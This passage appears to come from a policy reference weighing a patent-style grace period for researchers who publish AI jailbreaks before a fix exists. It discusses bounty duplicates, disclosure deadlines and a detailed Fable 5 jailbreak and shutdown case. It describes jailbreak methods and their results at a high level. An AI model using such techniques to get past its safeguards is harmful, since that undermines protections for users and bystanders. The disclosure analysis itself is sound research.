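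When many reports point to one widespread problem, HackerOne's standard is to pay the first three in full and perhaps add a single bonus for the rest. If a bounty program did the same for jailbreaks, fewer people would go unpaid because of a difficult judgment about whether two jailbreaks are the same.

### Is a dated publication enough?

The main objection to a priority shield is that Ines already has one. Her paper is dated, so anyone who publishes the same jailbreak later will look like the second finder. Paul Ginsparg, who helped start the preprint server arXiv, made this argument about physics. He said that stealing a result posted there "can't happen", because physicists accept the postings as dated claims to priority. Sara Monaco, who manages EMBO's peer review service, similarly said that in a priority dispute it's better to have a preprint than not.

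The objection is mostly right about academic credit. AI researchers use preprints heavily and can easily check which paper came first, so a formal shield would add little beyond the kind of protection EMBO gives authors against reviewers who ask for novelty.

A researcher who withholds evidence for safety gets weaker proof of priority than one who posts everything. Vale and Hyman's *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* divides priority into disclosure, when a scientist releases a finding, and validation, when other scientists judge whether it is correct and important. If Ines withholds her prompt, her paper proves that she announced a jailbreak on April 15, but nobody can validate the jailbreak. A rival who publishes a full version in June could say that Ines had something different, or nothing at all.

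A clear date doesn't guarantee attention either. In the races Hill and Stein studied, a well-known lab that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%, even though everyone could see who had published first. Ines is an independent researcher, so if a famous lab repeated her work, people could easily end up citing the lab instead. A priority shield wouldn't change that, because it can't make people cite the right paper.

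The objection is weakest for bounties, where there is no agreement on how much a publication date should count. A company could treat Ines's paper as a reason to pay her rather than the stranger, but it could also decide that the flaw was already known and pay nobody.

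## What differs when the disclosed item is a model weakness?

The case for giving Ines something like Ana's grace period depends on how closely a jailbreak resembles a battery coating. Written out as an argument, the comparison has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who publishes early can lose something that belongs to her.
2. Her publication teaches the public something useful.
3. Something is still missing when she publishes, and somebody can supply it later.
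4. A single known party can supply it.
5. A fixed period gives that party enough time.
6. She therefore deserves protection during that period.

Ana's situation satisfies all five premises. She could lose her patent, and her paper explains how to make the coating. The only thing missing is a patent application, which she has a year to file herself. When Ines publishes, the weakness she describes has no fix, and she can't make one.

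### Premise 1: she can lose something that belongs to her

A patent would give Ana the right to stop manufacturers from making the coating or to charge them for permission, and the grace period preserves her chance to get that right. Ines has no such right to preserve, since nobody needs her permission to test or block her jailbreak. It would be alarming if they did, because the developer would have to pay her before it could protect the public. Intellectual Weapons hoped to make money in roughly this way.

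But people do sometimes claim to own an exploit. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian article *A New Unfixable Flaw in Apple Chips Opens the Way to an iPhone Jailbreak* (2026) reports that Paradigm Shift, a Barcelona company that sells hacking tools to governments, published details of an iPhone flaw called usbliter8 in June 2026. A month later, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reported that a researcher had been accused in a lawsuit of stealing valuable trade secrets, and that a judge had ordered the exploit offline.

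If that claim succeeds, an exploit can be a kind of property. But a trade secret lasts only as long as the secrecy does, so this kind of ownership rewards people who publish nothing and would be useless to an early discloser. It probably doesn't threaten Ines, because she found the jailbreak herself and trade secret law generally allows independent discovery. A researcher who worked for a company that sells jailbreaks would face more legal risk.

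The priority and liability shields would protect what Ines can lose. The patent rule is a useful guide for priority, but immunity would have to work differently. If the developer could sue her once the grace period ended, it would wait until then. A fixed period could determine which publications qualify, but their immunity would have to be permanent.

### Premise 2: her publication teaches the public something useful

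A patent application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it. In a jailbreak paper, the details that let other researchers check the finding also let attackers use it. The US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. But such orders are reserved for unusual inventions, whereas almost every jailbreak paper carries this risk of misuse to some degree.

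One answer is that attackers will find the weakness anyway. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which showed that outsiders could extract part of a company's model, argues that the flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it. Another group had discovered the same flaw at about the same time, which supports the argument in that case. The argument is much less convincing for a jailbreak that took an expert months to develop. Even with this argument available, the researchers waited to publish until all the affected products had protections in place.

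Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, went further and recommended that researchers include working exploits when they disclose flaws in machine-learning systems. They thought this was less risky than with ordinary software, because the attacks were unreliable outside the laboratory. In one of their examples, a pattern painted on a missile launcher hides it from an image-recognition system, but the attack fails if the system recognizes the launcher from another angle in even one frame. Their advice is less sound now, because a chatbot jailbreak is often text that anyone can paste in, and it needs to work only once.

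Their advice about whom to tell has remained more relevant. They argued that if a vendor can't repair its system, disclosure should also inform the people who use it, because those people are accepting the risk. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) similarly argues that disclosure lets affected parties make informed decisions even when repair is impractical, and notes that they can usually replace one language model with another fairly easily.

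This works for some of the people at risk. A shop that runs its customer service on the model could read Ines's paper and switch to a competing model. But if a criminal uses the model to target someone, that person can't protect themselves by switching, and may never have used the model. Publishing a jailbreak therefore warns customers much better than bystanders, although bystanders may suffer the worst harm.

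The analogy is weakest here because anyone who offers Ines protection has to ask whether she should have published, and the answer depends on what she included. A patent examiner has no reason to ask that about Ana's paper.

### Premise 3: somebody can supply what is missing

Most software bugs are coding mistakes that a programmer can correct in one place. Lohn and Hoffman pointed out that a machine-learning model learns its behavior from data, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct. The remedies available in 2022 were discouraging. The winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers harder to fool cut their accuracy from 79% to 62% and required extra training on over a billion images. The same kind of trick still worked more than half the time. When OpenAI noticed a bug that affected GPT-3, it decided the problem wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model,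 at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

Chatbot developers now rely partly on classifiers, which are separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. A company can update a filter without retraining the model, so some fixes take less work. How complete a fix can be depends on what the researcher has published.

| What the researcher publishes | What the developer can do | How complete is the fix? |
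|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the service around the model, such as a data leak | Change the service | Often complete |
| One jailbreak prompt for a model on the developer's servers | Add it to a filter or to the training data | Usually stops that prompt, but a reworded version may still work |
| A technique behind many jailbreaks | Build broader filters and train the next model to resist | Usually partial |
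| A way to misuse an ability that customers want | Restrict the ability | Complete only if customers lose the ability too |
| A jailbreak for a model that people have downloaded | Release a safer version | None for the copies people already have |

Google has said problems like jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and say some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Figures from 0DIN, Mozilla's program for collecting AI flaws, give them some support. 0DIN tested three Claude models and found 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for the later Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before testing finished.

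This is a large improvement, but 0DIN tests models against catalogs of known attacks, so the decline mainly suggests that developers can block attacks that researchers have already found. It is weaker evidence about new jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques already public. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that got prohibited cyber content on every query it tested, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure.

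*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that people can get around all of the main safeguards, including refusal training, classifiers, and "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. But the NCSC and the AI Security Institute said that bounty programs could help with these weaknesses in the way that disclosure already helps with software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

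The optimists and pessimists seem to be talking about different things. A developer can probably stop Ines's prompt within weeks, but it can't promise that no other prompt will work. Anthropic drew a similar distinction, according to SecurityWeek, when it said that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a longstanding weakness of nearly all large language models. A grace period would apply to one publication at a time, so whether the developer can fix the published jailbreak matters more than whether it can end jailbreaking.

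Some weaknesses will be hard to fix, even narrowly. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris on the Fable 5 jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to fix faulty code. No developer would want to remove that ability from a coding tool.

The hardest version of this problem arose in July 2026, when the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said he had a jailbreak technique that was nearly impossible to patch, and withheld it. A month earlier, he had published a jailbreak of Fable 5 that went viral, although Anthropic denied that it defeated the model's safety systems. It isn't clear whether any developer later obtained or blocked the withheld technique. His claim deserves some caution because outsiders can't check it without the details, and jailbreakers gain status by finding techniques that developers can't stop.

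If he was right, a rule that made him wait for a fix would have kept him from publishing indefinitely, but publishing would have given attackers a method that nobody could take away.

### Premise 4: a single known party can supply it

Ana can file her application without anyone else's cooperation, but Ines depends on the developer, and probably on several, because a technique that works on one company's model often works on others. *Policy Pulse* describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs in a single company's product.

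In an early attempt to report a shared weakness, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues told several vendors that a single change to a text, invisible to human readers, could mislead their commercial language systems. Piao and colleagues, citing Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022), report that the researchers received little response and that most of the vendors didn't fix the problem at the time.

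Those systems were older than today's chatbots, but a larger disclosure in 2025 had mixed results too. For *Whisper Leak* (2025), researchers notified 28 providers in June about a flaw that could let an eavesdropper work out what somebody was discussing with a language model. According to the paper, OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, and several still hadn't responded after repeated messages. The researchers published in November, saying they had given "willing vendors" enough time.

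By contrast, every affected product had protections in place before the researchers published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The researchers also sent advance copies to companies that might have the same flaw. Vendors probably responded better partly because this flaw exposed their own secrets. Their policies also favor reports of this kind of flaw. Of the policies Piao and colleagues studied that mentioned model extraction, 90% accepted reports of it, a far higher rate than for jailbreaks. Ines is asking companies to fix something that mostly harms other people, so she should probably expect a response closer to the one Boucher got.

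A researcher may also struggle to work out whom to tell. Many AI products run on another company's model, and Piao and colleagues note that researchers can't always find out whose. Researchers who had found a flaw affecting several developers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report it. Often the report had to go to several separate systems that each required different information. The group's FLARE-AI tool is meant to let a researcher send one report to all of them.

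A bounty program's non-disclosure agreement can make it harder to report a flaw that several companies' models share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether someone who has submitted a jailbreak under OpenAI's or Anthropic's agreement may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Researchers may also publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

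Many academics may not attempt coordinated disclosure. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* surveyed research on the security of language systems and found no paper that reported whether its authors had tried it, though some may have done so without mentioning it. After a response like the one Boucher received, a researcher could reasonably conclude that writing to every vendor is a waste of time.

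When several companies' models share a flaw, it is harder to say whether a paper was published "before a fix." If five companies have the flaw and three have repaired it, Ines's paper would come after a fix for some users and before one for others. If she has to wait for all five, her publication date depends on the slowest company.

Open-weight models make this harder still, because a developer can release a safer version but can't recall the files that people have already downloaded. US government testers judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. After its release, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* warned that disclosure programs now have to consider fine-tunes, which are copies that other people have trained further, because nobody controls them. Lohn and Hoffman had foreseen that once users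 adapt a model, a weakness may exist in one copy and not in another, and one patch may not suit them all.

A published jailbreak may do less damage when the model is open-weight. People who run the model on their own computers can often train the refusals out of it, so they gain little from a jailbreak. Companies that offer the model to their own customers gain more from publication, because they can add filters once they know about the weakness, and a public paper may be the only practical way to reach them all. The case for early publication is therefore unusually strong for open-weight models, but researchers who study them need less protection because they have no account that could be suspended.

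### Premise 5: a fixed period is long enough

Ana's grace period ends when she files or after a year, whichever comes first. If Ines's protection lasted until the developer fixed the weakness completely, it might never end.

Security researchers have mostly dealt with missing fixes by setting a publication deadline that runs from the date of the report. Under Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the company publishes the details 30 days after a patch if the patch arrives within the usual 90 days. modzero's *Disclosure Policy* offers the same 14-day extension as Project Zero, but modzero publishes on the original date if it doesn't expect a fix by the end of the extension. An unfixable flaw can therefore become public two weeks before one that is almost fixed. Delaying publication gives little benefit if the vendor still won't have a fix when the delay ends.

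The British government has taken nearly the opposite position on some software. Lohn and Hoffman quote its policy of not disclosing flaws in products that are unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing a single flaw in them brings "no security benefit". If officials treated AI models as vulnerable by design, they could justify keeping most model weaknesses secret permanently. Researchers could then never warn the companies and customers who might add their own protections.

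Developers eventually retire the models on their servers, but a published jailbreak can still work on newer ones. At least 11 jailbreaks still worked on Fable 5 when 0DIN tested it, and an attacker would have had plenty of time to use the others before the older models were retired.

The better solution is to end the period with something the researcher can do herself, such as Ana's filing. Ines could have a fixed time after publishing to send a complete report to the developers she knows are affected. Her protection would then depend on whether she met that deadline, not on whether anyone had found a complete fix.

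### Are these only differences of degree?

Computer security has arguably faced most of these problems before. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws were in computer processors, so the fixes took a long time and made computers slower. Flaws in communication protocols can be just as hard to fix, because every device that uses the protocol may have to change. Old software causes similar problems. In 2017, the WannaCry attack badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service because the service still used Windows XP systems that had no patch for a known flaw.

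The usbliter8 flaw is an even clearer example because it is in the boot ROM, the first code that runs when an iPhone turns on, and Apple can't change that code after making the chip. iClarified's *Unpatchable BootROM Exploit 'usbliter8' Released for iPhone XS Through iPhone 11* (2026) lists the XS, XR, second-generation SE and iPhone 11 models among the affected devices. Paradigm Shift published anyway and told owners that moving to newer hardware was the most effective protection.

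The reply is right that other technologies also have flaws without fixes, and that the lack of a fix doesn't by itself make publication wrong. The court in Arnhem let the Radboud researchers publish even though NXP couldn't repair the cards already in use. But a difference in how often full fixes are possible can still be large enough to require a different rule. Disclosure deadlines work for software because vendors can repair most bugs in time. If partial fixes are normal for model weaknesses, someone has to decide how much of a fix is enough.

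The iPhone flaw is also easier to contain than an AI jailbreak. An attacker needs physical access to the phone, and the number of vulnerable phones falls every year as people replace them. Attackers can jailbreak an AI model from anywhere, and the same technique may work on the next version of the model.

The grace-period analogy still holds, because a researcher who finds a weakness that five companies can only partly repair still has a reputation to lose and may still face a lawsuit. But since fixes are partial, multiple developers are involved and there is no end date, the grace period needs a deadline that doesn't depend on a fix, and somebody has to coordinate the reports.

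The difference in rights defeats the most literal version of the proposal. Ines should not have power over who may use or block her jailbreak, so a grace period meant to preserve that power would have no purpose. A rule that protected only her credit and immunity would avoid this objection.

The danger of publishing a model weakness is harder to deal with. A patent grace period can cover every invention because the public usually benefits from reading about one, and patent law rewards inventors who explain everything. A rule for AI flaws that rewarded full explanation would give the most protection to the most dangerous papers. The rule would instead have to favor researchers who describe the weakness but withhold the working method, as Pliny did. An inventor who withheld that much from a patent application would probably not get a patent.

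## Does publishing before a fix make users safer?

Protecting researchers who publish before a fix exists would make early publication less risky for them, so more of them would do it. That is desirable only if it leaves people safer on balance. For ordinary software, there is fairly good evidence that the prospect of publication makes vendors repair flaws faster. There is much less evidence that users benefit when a flaw is made public before it is repaired, and very little evidence on either question for AI models.

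### The arguments on each side

The main argument for early publication is that it puts pressure on the vendor. A vendor can delay acting on a private report, but it has to explain the delay once customers and journalists know about the flaw. Users who learn of the flaw can also turn off a feature or switch products, and defenders, such as companies with similar products, learn what to look for in their own systems.

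However, attackers read the same papers and usually act on them faster than ordinary users do. From publication until a fix arrives, everyone who relies on the product is exposed to attackers who might never have found the flaw on their own. A vendor in a hurry may also ship a bad fix.

These arguments are partly about different events. Pressure works mostly through the threat of publication. If a vendor believes the threat and fixes the flaw in time, nobody publishes it unfixed. The harm to users comes when the vendor ignores the threat and the researcher carries it out.

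### The economics of a deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this threat in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a social planner, such as the CERT Coordination Center, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Faster patches cost the vendor more, while slower ones leave users exposed for longer. Because the vendor bears only part of the users' losses, it tends to patch later than would be best overall. The planner can correct this by shortening the secret period.

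To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a vendor can make a patch in 4 weeks for $500,000 or in 12 weeks for $200,000. Attacks cost $50,000 a week while the flaw is secret and $250,000 a week once it is public, and the vendor bears a fifth of those losses.

| | Patch in 4 weeks | Patch in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Total attack losses if the flaw stays secret | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Total attack losses if the planner publishes after 4 weeks | $200,000 | $2.2 million |
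| Cost to the vendor if the flaw stays secret | $540,000 | $320,000 |
| Cost to the vendor if the planner publishes after 4 weeks | $540,000 | $640,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor takes 12 weeks to release a patch, although releasing it in four would cost society less ($700,000 rather than $800,000, counting both the patch and the attacks). With a four-week deadline, the vendor meets it and attackers never get to use the published flaw.

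The result depends heavily on how much of the loss the vendor bears. If the vendor bore a twentieth instead of a fifth, the slow patch would cost it $310,000 even after publication, and the fast patch would cost it $510,000. The vendor would then ignore the deadline, and total attack losses would reach $2.2 million. A deadline can also fail if the vendor cannot work faster.

Arora, Telang and Xu extended the model to cover patch quality and workarounds that users can apply before the patch arrives. They found that giving a vendor more time does not always produce a better patch. Workarounds generally let the planner set a shorter deadline, but they can raise the total cost because users who can't apply them are left exposed.

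The model gives no figure for the best deadline in practice. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) measured how vendors behave, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment as when the flaw was secret. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of patching each day while the flaw was secret, the chance would rise to almost 5% after disclosure, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20.

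Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and patched more slowly when someone other than CERT had disclosed the flaw. That slower response is discouraging for Ines, since an independent researcher may put less pressure on vendors than a well-known institution does. The study measured patches, not attacks. A vendor that patches in 20 days instead of 50 still leaves users exposed to a public flaw for 20 days, which could be worse than 50 days of exposure to a secret one.

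Whether publishing before a fix is worse for users depends on how many attackers would have found the flaw without help. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, disclosure gives the hacker valuable information. Vendors in the model disclose a flaw by releasing an update, so the result applies only loosely to publication before a fix. But the reasoning suggests that secrecy should protect users less as AI makes searching easier.

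### Google Project Zero's terms

Google Project Zero sets the best-known disclosure deadline. A vendor has 90 days from the team's report to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch's release, because a software patch protects only people who have installed it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes the details that day, unless the vendor has obtained an extension of up to 14 days, in which case the team publishes them on day 120.

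When the team finds evidence that attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets a much shorter deadline of 7 days, with a possible 3-day extension. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team still waits 30 days after the patch before publishing. The shorter deadline makes sense because secrecy does little to protect users once attackers know about the flaw.

Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google Project Zero, within about a week of reporting a flaw, also publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the report date and the date the deadline expires. The trial was still running in November 2026, when the team's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws in Apple software reported on October 30, with deadlines 90 days later, on January 28, 2027. Project Zero made the 90-day deadline popular and has kept it, even though others now want to shorten it.

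Google Project Zero (2019) says in an FAQ, which it has since updated, that it extended disclosure deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One exception was for Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed secret for 216 days. It also says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. These figures suggest that credible deadlines make vendors respond faster, but Google chose the two examples itself, and the vendors may have improved for other reasons.

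### Has AI made the 90-day window obsolete?

Himanshu Anand, whose duplicate report about an online shop came up earlier, argued in 2026 that the 90-day window no longer works. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he thinks the window rests on four assumptions: whoever reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it, anyone else will take a while to find it, the vendor has a head start on attackers, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into a working attack.

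Anand tested the last assumption. He downloaded the code changes in some security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and used a language model to help build an attack from them. This took 30 minutes, while experienced engineers used to need days.

His example against giving vendors a head start is a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, had arranged a five-day embargo so that Linux distributors could prepare patches together. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw.

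Dirty Frag is good evidence that embargoes have become harder to keep, but it gives researchers little reason to do without them. The attacks followed publication without a patch, which Kim had tried to prevent. AI seems to have made both waiting and publishing early riskier. The React example mainly undermines the 30 days of silence after a patch, since anyone with the patch can work out the flaw. It has little bearing on the 90 days before a patch. Anand himself recommends shorter deadlines and much faster patching rather than giving up on deadlines.

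Some maintainers have even considered no longer using secrecy to handle flaws that researchers find with language models. Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to do this, and to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, in the April 2026 mailing-list discussion where Bagnall gave his estimate for duplicates in Samba.

Greg Dahlman replied that how easily others can find a flaw depends on how the researcher found it. A flaw found by running a small free model on a home computer is probably easy for others to find, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing may not be. He also argued that AI has made flaws much easier to find but not that much easier to fix. Dropping the embargo doesn't give maintainers more time, and it makes every report an emergency that interrupts other repairs.

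Dahlman's second point is the strongest reply to the case for immediate publication, because pressure helps only if the vendor has spare capacity. In the invented example above, a vendor that already has a hundred urgent flaws to repair can't produce a patch in four weeks, however much it spends.

Melissa Hathaway similarly sees the growing gap between discovery and repair as a reason for more coordination. Her article calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate patching on a large scale, according to the abstract reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026). Four Comcast employees argue in an Aspen Digital paper that coordinated disclosure sped up security in the past by reducing panic and turning discoveries into fixes. They say that the process, rather than the flaws, needed to be public. They offer this as a lesson from history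 and don't measure it, and Comcast has an interest in orderly disclosure because it has to patch its own systems.

The debate has mostly moved toward shorter windows, like those in Anthropic's policy for 2027.

### What carries over to AI models?

The argument about patches hardly applies to a closed model. When a developer adds a filter on its own servers, attackers have no code to download and study, and every user is protected at once. The extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches would therefore serve little purpose for Ines's jailbreak, unless the jailbreak also worked on other companies' models or on downloaded models.

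However, publishing a jailbreak can expose people sooner than disclosing a software flaw. A researcher can describe a software flaw in some detail and still leave attackers with work to do, although AI has reduced how much. Attackers can use a published jailbreak prompt immediately, so people are exposed from publication until the developer responds.

The developer may also bear a smaller share of the losses than a software vendor does, because jailbreaks often harm people who are not the developer's customers. In the invented example, a deadline stopped working when the vendor's share fell from a fifth to a twentieth, and the same could happen with jailbreaks. The pressure to fix them would then have to come from embarrassment, lost business customers or regulators.

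Developers can often respond faster, though, by updating a filter, so Ines's developer may need less than 90 days. If it can finish in three weeks, the remaining time mainly protects a company that hasn't read the report.

### How much should a researcher publish?

Ines could stay silent, say only that she has found a jailbreak, describe what it makes the model do, or publish the working prompt.

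| What she publishes | Pressure on the developer | Value to customers and other researchers | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists in a named model, and she reported it on March 1 | Low, unless people already trust her | They know that a report is pending | Very little |
| The effects: which safeguards failed, how often, and on which models | Moderate to high | Customers can judge their own risk, but nobody can verify the finding | Some, because attackers learn where to look |
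| The working method | High | Researchers can verify it and other developers can test for it | A great deal until developers block it |

Project Zero's early notices are a model for the lowest level. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, Willis said that the team would hold back technical details, demonstration code and anything else that would materially help people find the flaw until the deadline expired. It is reasonable to claim that the notices themselves don't give such help for software as large as Apple's, where knowing that a flaw exists somewhere narrows the search very little.

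A notice of this kind about a jailbreak would be even safer but less useful. Most people in the field already assume that every model has some jailbreak, so they would learn almost nothing from an announcement that Ines has found another. The notice would still put a public date on her report, so customers could see if months went by without a response.

Before a fix exists, publishing a vulnerability's effects without the method is probably the best choice in most cases. Suppose Ines reports that her jailbreak got answers to 80 of 100 questions the model should have refused, worked on three companies' models, and needed no special skill. A business that uses one of those models could then add its own checks. The developer could not dismiss the problem as trivial without contradicting her figures, though it could accuse her of inventing them. To answer that, she would need an independent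 person to see the method in confidence and confirm the results.

The working method has the most scientific value, but most of that value remains after a delay, since other researchers can reproduce her results in June almost as well as in April. The main reason to publish the method before a fix is that attackers are already using it. In that case, keeping it secret mostly prevents defenders from learning what they face.

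With very simple jailbreaks, the three levels can merge. If a model does something it shouldn't in response to an ordinary request, describing the effect also reveals the method, as happened in the most consequential jailbreak report so far.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking to release without strong protections, and Fable 5 was supposed to have them.

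Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

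Other accounts make the contact sound less accidental. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

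The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

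At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

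Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It said that asking the model to fix faulty code had turned up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over findings like these would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

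The government's supporters thought Anthropic was too dismissive. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

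Katie Moussouris runs the vulnerability management company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. She read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. She judged that they had not really bypassed a safeguard, because they had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. She thought nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defense. Kahn (2026) summarized her view a little differently, writing that the jailbreak was easy but the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

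Moussouris has unusual expertise and sits on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. According to CyberScoop, she was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter against the controls. She said colleagues who signed it had not seen the paper, so the letter shows broad opposition to the order but does little to confirm her reading of the evidence.

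The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity.

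Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the results of its review with the government and Amazon. Several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too. These results largely support Moussouris's view that the finding was weak, but they come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion.

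Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to an older model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris said she had predicted this. The pressure produced a fix within three weeks, but the problem may not have needed one, and the fix hinders people who use the model to repair software.

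### Was private reporting the safer course?

Private reporting is not always safer for users. Amazon's researchers told the developer about their method instead of publishing it, and their company told the government, yet hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model.

Secrecy made the finding harder to assess. Officials found the report alarming, Anthropic called it trivial, and almost nobody else could check. If the paper had been public, outside researchers could have run the same tests on other models over the weekend. Anthropic had said from the first day that other models could do the same, but it released its detailed comparison only when the dispute was over. The company also described the technique publicly long before it had a filter, apparently because it thought the description harmless. Fable 5 was offline, so nobody could have used the technique on it anyway.

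Publication might not have prevented the shutdown, though. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive for the controls, as CyberScoop reported. Officials who distrusted the company could have reacted just as strongly to a public paper. But Pliny the Liberator published a Fable 5 jailbreak the same month, and these accounts all attribute the shutdown to Amazon's private report. Who made the report, and who received it, seems to have mattered more than whether it was public.

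The case is also a poor test of coordinated disclosure, because Anthropic got almost none of the time a reporter normally gives a vendor. The government learned of the jailbreak within two days of the model's release and demanded a response the next day. Under Project Zero's terms, Anthropic would have had until September to investigate, and it could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before anyone decided whether the finding was serious.

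Ines has nearly the opposite problem, because her developer has not replied in six weeks and she can't raise her jailbreak on a call with the White House. A private report protects users only if the recipient reads it and can judge its severity. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If her developer did the same, Ines would have much less reason to publish in April.

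## How could such a grace period be designed, and where would it fail?

The design below is this reference's own and appears not to have been proposed before, though almost all of its parts come from existing disclosure policies, safe harbors and patent law. A researcher gets protection by filing a dated report. She can then say publicly what the flaw does, but must withhold the working method for a while. The wait ends even if no developer ever produces a fix.

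### The rules

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | She sends a full report to every developer she knows is affected. On the same day, a public register lists the developers, the date and a code that later identifies the report |
| Late filing | If she has already published the effects, she has 14 days to do this, and her priority runs from the publication date |
| Who qualifies | Anyone who found the flaw through good-faith research, with or without an employer or university. People who signed a non-disclosure agreement covering the finding do not qualify |
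| Effects | She may publish these at any time |
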